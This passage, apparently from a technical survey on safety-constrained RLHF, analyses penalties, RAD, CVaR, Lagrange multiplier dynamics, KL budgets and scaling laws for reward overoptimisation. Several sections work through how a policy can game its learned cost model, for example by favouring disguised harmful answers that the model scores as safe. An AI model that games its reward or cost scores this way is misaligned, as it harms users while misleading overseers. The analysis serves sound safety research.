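with a fixed λ and a KL penalty. RePO takes the positive part of each response's cost and then averages, whereas this formula averages first. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero. Safety compensation therefore remains. In the training code, the cost term switches on only when the average over a batch exceeds the limit. The two penalties would coincide only for a batch of one response.

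Pandit and colleagues chose to constrain the average because, they argue, enforcing safety for each response would require a worst-case constraint over every possible response, which would make the optimisation brittle. This objection applies to a method that targets the single largest violation. RePO averages the violations, and its training runs did not show this brittleness.

A fixed penalty does remove the delay while an adaptive multiplier climbs. It can also hold the average exactly at the limit, provided it is large enough, which is why optimisation theory calls it an exact penalty. The required size is the most reward the policy could gain for each extra unit of average cost. Below that, breaking the limit pays. Above it, every unit of violation costs more than it earns. Nobody knows this exchange rate before training, so Pandit and colleagues prove a cruder condition. If rewards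 never exceed R_max in size, the best policy's average cost is at most τ + ε whenever

λ ≥ R_max / ε

The proof compares a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε with one that respects it. The first policy's penalty is greater than R_max, so its total is below zero, while the second has no penalty, so its total is at least zero and it must be better. The last step works only if rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as −R_max, the same argument requires λ ≥ 2R_max / ε, and including the KL penalty raises the requirement further.

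Pandit and colleagues used λ = 20 in their main runs. With rewards between 0 and 10, the condition guarantees only that the overshoot is at most 0.5. That is half of their cost scale, which runs from 0 to 1, so the bound would be close to no guarantee. They say they chose a moderate λ by experiment and did not use R_max.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. When the researchers kept Safe RLHF's cost model and changed only the penalty, people judged 67.5% of responses to JailbreakBench prompts safe, up from 57.0%, and 62.5% both safe and helpful, up from 47.0%. On the researchers' own prompts, the safe share rose from 64.0% to 70.3%. With their semantic classifier as the cost model, the same change raised that share from 75.3% to 93.6%. Because people judged the responses, these gains approximate improvements in true cost. They cannot come from removing safety compensation.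 They more likely arose because the cost term carried more weight whenever it was active.

Too much weight on safety reduces helpfulness. At λ = 30, every response in the researchers' test scored as safe, but many received low rewards, including borderline answers that had been safe and useful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many jailbreak responses stayed unsafe. The usable range may be narrow, and it depends on the scales of the reward and cost models, so the value 20 does not carry over to a different pair.

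### Comparing whole cost distributions

Neither the average cost nor the share of unsafe responses measures how bad the worst responses are. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, points out that satisfying an average constraint does not determine how cost is distributed. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's, a method they call Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

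The comparison uses quantiles. Write Q(q) for the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed, so that Q(0.9) is the cost with 90% of responses at or below it. A new policy's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference policy's if

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1

This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. With equal numbers of responses, one can check it by sorting both sets by cost and comparing them rank by rank. It also means that, for any cost threshold between safe and unsafe, the new policy has no more responses above the threshold than the reference policy.

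Dominance is demanding, and many pairs of policies fail it in both directions. A spectral risk measure instead reduces the distribution to one number by taking a weighted average of the quantiles:

ρ_w = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq

The weights w(q) add up to 1 and never fall as q rises, so costly responses count at least as much as safe ones. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight evenly on the worst tenth gives the average cost of that tenth, called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The constraint is then CVaR ≤ limit, as in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026).

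Take a reference policy and two new policies, each with five responses sorted from safest to most costly:

| | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs | −4, −2, 0, 3, 8 | −5, −3, −1, 1, 4 | −12, −9, −6, −1, 10 |
| Average | 1.0 | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Responses above zero | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average positive part (RePO) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| CVaR, worst two of five | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
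| CVaR, worst one of five | 8 | 4 | 10 |

Policy A's costs are lower than the reference policy's at every rank, so they are stochastically smaller. Policy B has a much lower average cost and fewer unsafe responses, but its worst response is worse than anything the reference policy produced. Someone who cares about how often a policy fails would choose B, and someone who cares about its worst failures would choose A.

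RAD doesn't impose dominance itself. It requires a minimum amount of improvement:

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The positive part here discards every rank at which the new policy got worse. With equal weights, policy A improves by 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4 at the five ranks, an average of 1.8. Policy B improves by 8, 7, 6 and 4 but gets worse by 2 at the top rank. RAD counts that loss as zero and records an average improvement of 5.0. If κ is 1.5, both policies pass, and B passes by far more. This is a form of compensation between ranks, which RAD is meant to prevent.

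Chittepu and colleagues state that the constraint lowers the risk measure by at least κ minus the weighted amount by which some ranks got worse, so a reduction of the full κ is guaranteed only if that amount is zero. They say it typically approaches zero near convergence, but they publish only net differences, which cannot confirm this. Putting all the weight on the worst fifth catches policy B, because the policy only gets worse there, but weights that rise steadily with rank do not catch it.

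RAD can also miss a response that becomes unsafe, because it pools the costs from all prompts before sorting them. Suppose the reference policy's costs are −4 on a medical question and +8 on a question about weapons, while a new policy's are +7 and −5. The new policy passes the dominance test because its sorted costs (−5 and +7) are lower at both ranks than the reference policy's (−4 and +8), even though its medical answer has gone from safe to unsafe.

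### RAD's results

To train with this constraint, Chittepu and colleagues sample responses, score them, and estimate the quantiles of the learned cost. They rewrite the rank-by-rank comparison as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. They then smooth the problem so that it has a gradient they can use for training. Each response gets extra credit for every quantile that its cost does not exceed.

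The base model was Qwen2.5-3B, and the preference data came from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The researchers required an improvement of κ = 10 over the reference policy. The reference policy's average cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to make the comparison fair. They trained each version with three random seeds.

The cost model scored 55% of the reference policy's responses to BeaverTails prompts as safe, and 93% of Safe RLHF's. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged whether RAD's or Safe RLHF's response to each prompt was less harmful.

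| RAD weighting | Scored safe, BeaverTails | HarmBench: won / tied / lost against Safe RLHF | Learned reward against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% | similar |
| 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% | lower |
| Worst tenth only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% | lower |
| Linear, 2q | 94% | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% | lower |
| Power, 3q² | 96% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% | similar |
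| Exponential | 96% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% | similar |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% | similar |

Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD models as consistently safer than the baselines, but two of the seven scored below Safe RLHF on BeaverTails. One of those two weighted all parts of the cost distribution equally, so comparing distributions did not help by itself. The five that scored higher all gave extra weight to the high-cost end of the distribution.

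CVaR had the highest share of responses scored safe, but its learned reward was lower than Safe RLHF's. Its average learned cost was also higher, which means it did worse on ordinary responses. On HarmBench its lead was under four percentage points, with a spread of seven or eight points between seeds. The evidence is best for the power weighting, which won 30.4% of comparisons and lost 20.7%, with a spread of two or three points on each and no visible drop in learned reward.

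In the experiment, Safe RLHF used PPO while RAD used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, so the constraint was not the only difference. It is also unclear whether the cost model was trained with safety labels. Chittepu and colleagues say they trained it on comparisons with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, but they also say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which adds those labels. If they left the labels out, nothing fixed the zero point that divides "safe" from "unsafe" in the BeaverTails column. The HarmBench results do not depend on that zero point, and they are more modest.

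### Failures too rare to train on

Enforcing a limit on the worst responses requires examples of them. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, only 12% of batches of 128 contain any. In the other 88%, RePO's penalty is zero, so training gets no signal about the failure. A CVaR constraint on the worst 1% has a similar problem, because its estimate depends on about one response per batch. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that estimators based on counting violations or on CVaR collapse when violations are rare.

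That paper's remedy uses only the average and the spread. By Cantelli's inequality, if costs have an average of −m and a standard deviation of s, the share at or above zero is at most

s² / (s² + m²)

With m = 5 and s = 5 the bound is 50%, and with s = 2 it is 14%. Every response in a batch contributes to m and s, so the estimate stays stable when violations are rare. However, the bound is conservative and would push a policy to make its costs uniform even where the variation is harmless, such as between a plain refusal at −15 and a good answer at −4.

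Another remedy is to generate failures deliberately. Finding the worst 1% of outputs by ordinary sampling means discarding the other 99%, so *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a separate sampler to produce low-reward outputs more often, which gives the policy more chances to learn from them.

When separate models score reward and cost, though, a response with low reward may not have high cost. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that applies CVaR to the reward and improves the responses with the lowest scores. If the reward measures only helpfulness, those responses may include refusals but not a thorough answer to a criminal. The method would then improve unhelpful answers without targeting dangerous ones.

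### How each choice treats a false acceptance

All these methods rely on the learned cost, so none of them can correct a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe. Under an average constraint, producing a dangerous answer scored at −10 more often lowers the average cost, which allows the model to produce other unsafe responses and still meet the constraint. RePO removes this offset, but it classes the answer as safe and trains on its reward alone, so a dangerous answer that sounds helpful still becomes more common.

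A stricter limit can increase this kind of harm. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A refusal has a learned reward of 0 and a learned cost of −5. An openly harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of +5. A disguised answer is just as harmful and has the same reward, but the cost model scores it at −1. With β = 1, the best policy under each rule is as follows.

| | Refusal | Openly harmful | Disguised harmful | All harmful |
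|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Reward only | 31% | 55% | 14% | 69% |
| Average cost at most 0 | 41% | 44% | 15% | 59% |
| Every cost at most 0 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 31% |

The strict limit is clearly better than a limit on the average, because it removes the openly harmful answer and cuts the harmful total from 59% to 31%. But some of the probability taken from that answer goes to the disguised one, which becomes twice as common. The cost model now scores every response as safe, even though the policy is three times as harmful as the starting policy.

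Emphasising the tail doesn't help with falsely accepted responses. Their learned costs are low, so CVaR ignores them and the other weightings discount them. The responses with the highest learned costs need not be the most dangerous either, since a high learned cost reflects certainty of harm more than severity. In the three-response example, a limit of −3 on every response would exclude the disguised answer, which scores −1. If the cost model had scored it at −6, that limit would have let it through too.

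## Running the optimiser and watching the multiplier

The training algorithm has to enforce the limit while the policy is still changing, whichever statistic developers choose to limit. It usually does this with the Lagrangian method, in which the multiplier λ sets an adjustable penalty for each unit of learned cost.

### One training step

Dai and colleagues published the full procedure for Safe RLHF. Each step has four parts:

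1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The frozen reward and cost models each give every response one score. Each token also carries a KL charge for departing from the reference policy.
3. PPO makes responses with a high value of reward minus λ times cost more probable, and the others less so. It limits the size of each update so that no single batch moves the policy far.
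4. The algorithm compares a moving average of the learned cost, C, with the threshold τ and updates the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (C − τ)

The step size α sets how fast λ reacts. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The order of updates can vary, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* updates the multiplier first so the new value applies to the current batch.

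The multiplier λ updates automatically, but people still have to tune the update rule. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two. They started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds, and quadrupled α after the first.

If λ settles at a steady value, that value is roughly how much reward would be lost by lowering the cost limit by one unit. If λ keeps climbing, the policy may be unable to meet the limit, or it may be learning too slowly. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) plots the usual healthy pattern, in which λ rose while the policy's cost was above the limit and fell once the cost dropped below it. Raising the cap on λ from 5 to 10 left the average scores identical to four decimal places, presumably because λ never reached 5.

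A falling λ is evidence only about learned cost. If training has shifted the policy towards harmful responses that the cost model scores at −5, λ falls just as it would if the policy had become safer.

### Lag and oscillation

The multiplier, λ, always reacts late. The moving average takes time to register a change in cost, λ takes several updates to respond, and the policy then needs many more batches to adapt to the new λ. By the time the cost falls below the threshold, λ may be far higher than necessary. The policy becomes too cautious, λ falls, the reward dominates again, and the cost rises back above the threshold.

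Safe RLHF's update rule makes this delay uneven because the size of each update depends on the current value of λ. With α = 0.01 and a steady violation of 5 units, λ doubles from 1 to 2 in about 10 updates. But if a long compliant stretch has brought λ down to 0.1, it needs about 180 updates to get back to 1. A policy that has looked safe for a long time therefore gets the slowest correction when its cost starts to rise.

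Cost can oscillate even when the cost signal is accurate. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained simulated robots in a simulator that reported every violation exactly. With PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, the cost oscillated around its limit, and some violations remained even when the limit was zero. Setting the limit at −0.1 or −1 made little difference. This doesn't show that a safety margin would fail for language models, because a learned cost can go below zero and the robots' cost could not. A denser cost, which penalised the robot for every step towards a hazard, brought violations close to zero, so the sparse original signal was part of the problem.

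*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows a language-model training run in which both the multipliers and the scores swing widely. Moskovitz and colleagues found the swings were worst when the threshold was in the middle of a score's range, and they warn that averaging several runs can hide them. Developers should therefore plot each run separately. Moskovitz and colleagues also kept momentum low in the multipliers' optimiser, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints.

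When a run oscillates, the choice of checkpoint matters a great deal. Picking the one with the lowest cost on a training batch partly selects for chance, so the comparison needs fresh prompts.

### What the optimistic method proves about the final policy

The standard theory for ordinary Lagrangian training guarantees convergence only for an average over the whole run, not for the single policy that developers release. Developers could reproduce the average behaviour by serving a randomly chosen checkpoint for each request, but some users would then get responses from checkpoints that break the safety limit. Averaging the checkpoints' weights does not average their behaviour.

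*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging the multiplier λ instead. In its experiment, the policy only chooses between two existing responses, so a formula gives the best policy for any λ, and the averaged λ determines the final policy. This shortcut isn't available for a language model that writes its own responses.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, from February 2026, addresses the final policy directly. It first explains why plain updates can fail. Suppose one player adjusts x to raise the product xy while another adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players move at once with a step size of 0.1, they spiral away from it, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step.

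The paper then gives a small RLHF problem with two responses, where the probability of the better-rated response is capped at 0.3, its probability under the reference policy. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, plain updates failed to converge, while the optimistic method converged. A stability calculation near the solution shows that, if both updates happen at once, the plain method converges whenever the multiplier's step size is below β / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.24. Smaller steps can therefore also fix the problem, though the multiplier then adjusts more slowly.

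The optimistic method takes a trial step to predict where the policy and multiplier are heading. It then goes back and takes the real step using that prediction, which damps the rotation. The main theorem bounds the distance from the current policy and multiplier to the optimal ones, and this bound shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem assumes exact calculations over all possible response distributions, bounded scores, the existence of a policy that meets the limit with some margin, and a reference policy that gives every response some minimum probability.

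For a neural network, the guarantee is weaker because the final policy converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of the neighbourhood depends on errors in the policy updates and on that minimum probability. The minimum is extremely small for responses hundreds of tokens long, so the guarantee may be very loose.

The experiment on Alpaca-7B used a simpler version that left the PPO update unchanged. It replaced the multiplier's latest gradient g_t with

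2g_t − g_{t−1}

If the violation has fallen from 3 to 2, for example, the rule updates λ as though the violation were already 1, so λ rises less and is less likely to overshoot. The step sizes in the experiment were deliberately large, with a policy learning rate about five times Safe RLHF's. At these step sizes, the optimistic version met the constraint, while ordinary training ended with worse safety scores. This is reasonable evidence that the correction helps an unstable run, but it does not show an advantage at ordinary step sizes. The same learned reward and cost models supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the experiment could not have detected over-optimisation. The theorem has the same limit, since its optimum is defined by the learned scores.

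### Seven fixed weights against one that adapts

A simpler option is to fix the weight on cost. Dai and colleagues trained policies on reward minus ν times cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then used GPT-4 to compare each policy with Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness.

With weights of 0.01 and 0.5, the policies became more helpful but less harmless, and with weights of 5, 10 and 100 they became more harmless but less helpful. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adaptive multiplier still improved on both.

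The result is a little surprising, because in theory a constant weight can do just as well. With a KL penalty, each fixed weight has exactly one best policy, and at the right weight this is also the best policy under the constraint. The right weight may have been between the values tested. It may also help to change the weight during training, keeping it high while the policy is unsafe and lowering it later. Moskovitz and colleagues favour a similar explanation for their own results, arguing that it helps to adjust the weights and policy together, and that even fixing the weights at their optimal values would not guarantee convergence.

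Pandit and colleagues found that a fixed penalty beat the adaptive multiplier, but their penalty switches off whenever the average cost is within the limit. The weights in Dai and colleagues' comparison always apply, so they keep pushing the policy towards firmer refusals after it has become safe. The two findings are compatible, and neither supports a constant weight that never switches off.

The adaptive method also has the practical advantage that developers choose its threshold in units of cost, which a calibrated cost model ties to a probability of harm. A fixed weight of 2 has no comparable meaning until someone has trained a policy with it.

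### The policy that training aims for

The formula for the best policy at a fixed λ, which the earlier two-response example used, follows in a few steps. Write s = r − λc for the combined score. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) · [ s(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( s(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = β · ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

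β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( (r(y) − λ · c(y)) / β )

The formula shifts probability towards responses with good learned scores, whether or not those scores are right. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* cautions that this shift is therefore not independent evidence that the reward model is accurate.

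Safe RLHF's loss leads to a slightly different formula. Dai and colleagues split the KL charge equally between reward and cost, then divided the whole objective by 1 + λ. They also added a term that keeps the policy close to its supervised training data. Leaving that term aside, the exponent becomes

2(r − λc) / ((1 + λ)β)

With their β of 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 4 increases the weight on cost from 10 to 16 and cuts the weight on reward from 10 to 4. The weight on cost never exceeds 20, however high λ goes. In the standard formula, the same increase in λ would raise the weight on cost from 10 to 40 and leave the weight on reward at 10.

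### Two routes from a scoring error to a harmful policy

Learned cost equals true cost h minus the amount by which the cost model understates it, h − c. The cost part of the exponential therefore splits into two factors:

exp(−λc / β) = exp(−λh / β) · exp( λ(h − c) / β )

The first factor makes harmful responses rarer, which is what developers want. The second makes a response more common the more the cost model understates its harm. Both contain the same multiplier λ, so raising it to enforce the constraint also amplifies the effect of the cost model's errors, which can lead to a harmful policy. When λ/β is 1, a response whose harm the model understates by 2 units becomes 7.4 times as common, relative to an equally harmful response that the model scores correctly. When λ/β is 2, the ratio is 55.

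The reward route works without a multiplier. A harmful response that the cost model accepts becomes more common because its learned reward is higher, and raising λ does not help. This happened in the two-response example, where the learned costs were equal.

Developers can use the formula to tell the routes apart by comparing a harmful response that the cost model accepted with a harmless response to the same prompt. Suppose λ is 1, and the harmful response has a reward 2 units higher and a learned cost 0.5 units lower. The reward then contributes four-fifths of the pressure towards the harmful response, and the cost term contributes one-fifth. Raising λ would make this worse, because the cost model wrongly scores the harmful response as safer.

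The two routes also differ in their remedies, since reducing the pressure on cost weakens the multiplier route but leaves the reward route open. Pandit and colleagues say that Safe RLHF's cost model can miss harmful responses that avoid alarming words, and such an error could contribute to over-optimisation by either route.

### Why meeting the limit can leave half the harm

A simple case with no reward illustrates the multiplier route. Suppose that, under the reference policy, true cost is Gaussian with mean 1.5 and variance 1. The cost model adds independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 1, so learned cost has mean 1.5 and variance 2.

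Without reward, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(−a · c) and rescales, where a = λ/β. For Gaussian variables, this lowers any mean by a times that variable's covariance with the learned cost. The results are

mean learned cost = 1.5 − 2a

mean true cost = 1.5 − a

KL divergence = a²

Setting a to 0.75 brings the mean learned cost to 0 and moves the policy 0.56 nats, but the mean true cost is still 0.75. Low scores come partly from low harm and partly from errors that happen to lower the score. The two have equal variance here, so half of the apparent improvement is real. Gao and colleagues call this pattern, in which the proxy is the truth plus noise, regressional Goodhart.

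The cost model in this example would put 75% of random pairs of responses in the right order, so it is not unusually bad. Dai and colleagues reported a ranking accuracy of 74% to 76% for theirs, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because they measured agreement with annotators who often disagreed with one another.

With β at 0.1, the whole shift requires a λ of only 0.075. A multiplier that looks negligible on a chart can still strongly affect the policy, so developers should record λ/β as well as λ.

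A margin solves the problem in this case. Lowering the threshold on learned cost to −1.5 requires a = 1.5, which brings the mean true cost to exactly 0 at 2.25 nats. But a developer who measured the gap between true and learned cost at the first stopping point would find 0.75, and a margin of that size would leave a true cost of 0.375, because the gap widens as the limit tightens. Measuring again and resetting the margin halves the remaining excess each time, so the developer would converge on the right margin but would need fresh labels at every round.

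The remedy depends on the cost model's errors being unrelated to harm. In the next table, the distribution of learned cost stays exactly the same, but the cost model understates worse harms by more. The error has a variance of 2.6 and a covariance of −0.8 with true cost in the second row, and a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 in the third.

| Cost model's error | Random pairs in the right order | True cost at the start | True cost when learned cost is 0 | True cost when learned cost is −1.5 |
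|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of harm | 75% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Understates worse harms | 55% | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| Understates worse harms severely | 38% | 1.5 | 1.88 | 2.25 |

The learned cost, the multiplier and the KL divergence are identical in all three rows, so the training logs would be identical too. The margin barely helps in the second row, where reaching a true cost of 0 would take 56 nats of KL divergence, and it does damage in the third. A ranking test on the reference policy's responses would expose errors this bad if they affected every kind of harm, but it could easily miss them if they affected only one kind, such as cleverly disguised instructions.

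Errors can also grow as the policy changes during training. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this for reward models, using a larger model as the gold evaluator. They sorted the responses generated during training by whether every token was plausible under a model of the reward model's training data, and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold evaluator on 75.91% of pairs when the response generated during training was plausible in this sense, and on 58.10% when it was not. The group of implausible responses grew as training went on.

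If a cost model lost accuracy in the same way, a margin calculated from the reference policy's responses would be far too small. In the Gaussian example, a ranking accuracy of 58% corresponds to an error variance of about 15, so lowering the learned cost by one unit would lower the true cost by only 0.06, compared with 0.5 before. The calculation also fails when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

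Adding reward back to the example raises the mean true cost. Suppose that more harmful responses earn more reward, enough to add 1 to the exponent for each unit of true cost. Holding the mean learned cost at 0 then requires a = 1.25, and the mean true cost is 1.25 instead of 0.75. Because the reward favours harmful responses, the multiplier rises to hold the learned cost down, and more of the compliance comes from responses whose costs the cost model understates.

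### Stopping each score where it ceases to track quality

Constraints can also be used to prevent over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues tried this in 2023 by finding the level at which each learned score stopped being a good guide to quality, then training the policy not to push the score past it. They called these levels proxy points.

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continuing everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. METEOR scored how closely each reply matched the human one in wording, and an intent score measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. The stand-in for true quality was an average of six other automatic measures, three of word overlap and three of diversity and length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose this average because it would reveal over-optimisation, and say they did not intend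 it to model human preferences.

"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" first describes policies trained on one score at a time, without a KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell as each score increased. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both scores peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. Because the two scores are correlated, this joint peak differed from the peaks found for each score separately, and it worked better as a target.

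The researchers tested three ways of using these levels:

| Method | Objective | Constraint on each score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | At least the proxy point | Among the best, but overshot on intent |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | Equal to the proxy point | Slightly the best at the end |
| All-PPO | Maximise both scores | At most the proxy point | Worse, probably because of unstable training |

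All-PPO most resembles Safe RLHF, because its objective and its constraint push the policy in opposite directions. In ξ-PPO, nothing pushes the policy further once both scores reach their targets, and the KL term pulls it back towards the reference policy. In Safe RLHF, the reward keeps pushing the policy after the cost has met its limit.

Both μ-PPO and ξ-PPO beat ordinary PPO. The researchers used ten runs to choose ordinary PPO's fixed weights and the same number to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO also held up better than ordinary PPO when they trained both for three times as long. The thresholds had to be fairly exact. Setting them 10% lower made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher let the scores rise past the useful range.

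To avoid the extra runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length. The algorithm tried a pair of thresholds, measured quality once the policy reached them, and used the result to choose the next pair. The search found good policies with much less computation, though it sometimes stopped at a local maximum. The range of achievable thresholds was small, which made good ones easier to find.

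All of these methods need the true measure of quality, which was free here because it was computed automatically. For a safety constraint, each measurement would require paying people to judge responses. The evidence also comes from one small model, one task and two scores.

Dai, Chen and colleagues later tested the idea on a larger scale, as one baseline for their own method. They trained Alpaca-7B against reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and used a gold evaluator built on Llama3-8B. The constraint kept the learned reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. They concluded that the learned reward alone may not show where over-optimisation begins. They also saw the instability typical of Lagrangian training.

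That test used a reward model, and researchers have an interest in seeing a rival method do badly. Still, its result matches the Gaussian table, where one value of the learned cost corresponds to three different values of the true cost. A threshold found in an earlier run reflects how score and quality were related for that run's policies. A new run can reach the same score with different responses, so developers need to keep measuring quality after the score stops changing.

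## Setting a KL budget and knowing what it bounds

Because the same learned cost can correspond to very different true costs, developers also limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. They can use a KL penalty with weight β, or a KL budget, which caps the divergence at a fixed K. They hope that a policy close to the reference will mostly give responses like the ones annotators labelled, where the cost model is accurate. Whether this works depends on how common the cost model's largest errors are.

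### What a few nats can guarantee

Write e = h − c for the amount by which the cost model understates a response's harm. If e is sub-Gaussian with scale s under the reference policy, then for every policy π

E_π(e) ≤ E_ref(e) + s · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

E_ref(e) is the average understatement before training. Developers can estimate it by having people label a sample of the reference policy's responses. The scale s describes how quickly large errors become rare. "Sub-Gaussian" means that, for every number t, the reference average of exp(t · (e − E_ref(e))) is at most exp(t²s²/2), so extreme errors are at least about as rare as under a Gaussian with standard deviation s. If the error always lies in an interval of width w, s is at most w/2.

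The proof takes three lines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use it for rewards, and it works unchanged for the error of a cost model. For any function f of the response,

E_π(f) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref(exp f)

Setting f to t · (e − E_ref(e)) and dividing by t shows that the average error can rise by at most KL/t + ts²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2KL)/s, where it equals s√(2KL).

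The bound and the identity between learned and true cost together limit the true cost. If a policy meets the learned-cost limit τ within a KL budget K, its average true cost is at most τ + E_ref(e) + s√(2K). With s = 1, the last term is 1 at half a nat, 2 at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats, so quadrupling the budget doubles this term. In the earlier two-response example, the understatement was 0 for one answer and 5 for the other, so s is at most 2.5. Training moved the policy 0.51 nats from the reference. The average understatement rose by 2, within the bound of 2.5.

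It is hard to know s, which can be far larger than the standard deviation of the cost model's error. Suppose a cost model understates harm by 10 on one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses and is exactly right on the rest. The standard deviation of its error is 0.1, but the smallest valid s is about 2.3. If training makes those responses a tenth of the output, the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.6 nats, yet the average understatement rises by 1.0. A developer who used the standard deviation in place of s would have expected a rise of at most 0.11. A labelled sample of 1,000 reference responses would contain none of the bad ones about 90% of the time, so ordinary labelling can't establish s.

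### Reading the KL figure

Training code uses sampled responses to estimate the KL divergence. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty at each token is β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference policy. The KL estimate is the sum of these differences over a response, averaged over many responses.

A small KL figure can correspond to a large change in the policy. A difference of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response. Averaging over prompts can hide even larger changes. If the average KL is 0.5 nats and all of it comes from the 2% of prompts that are hostile, the KL on those prompts averages 25 nats. Gao and colleagues point out that very small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. Logging KL separately for hostile prompts takes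 very little effort, and the bound above can be applied to those prompts alone if E_ref(e) and s have been estimated for them.

A fixed β sets only the penalty per unit of KL. How far the policy moves from the reference model still depends on the scale of the reward, the scale of the cost and the current multiplier.

### Scaling laws for reward over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of what happens as KL grows. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they held back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used either PPO or best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one the proxy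 scores highest.

With d = √KL, and gold scores measured from the starting policy's average, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a is the early rate of improvement and b is the strength of the over-optimisation that later cancels it. For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak. KL is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak, so a run that reaches seven times the peak's KL has lost nearly everything it gained. For best-of-N, the KL factor is 4. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small divergences.

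Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

As the proxy grew, *b* fell smoothly and, under reinforcement learning, *a* stayed almost the same, so larger proxies mainly delayed the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise sooner than one with 1.2 billion; the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

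Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mostly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" stops being true. They call this extremal Goodhart. Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline, because such noise only makes the gold score rise more slowly, as in the previous section's Gaussian example. A developer can allow for noise with a margin, but the decline is harder to allow for because the reference policy's responses don't show where it will begin.

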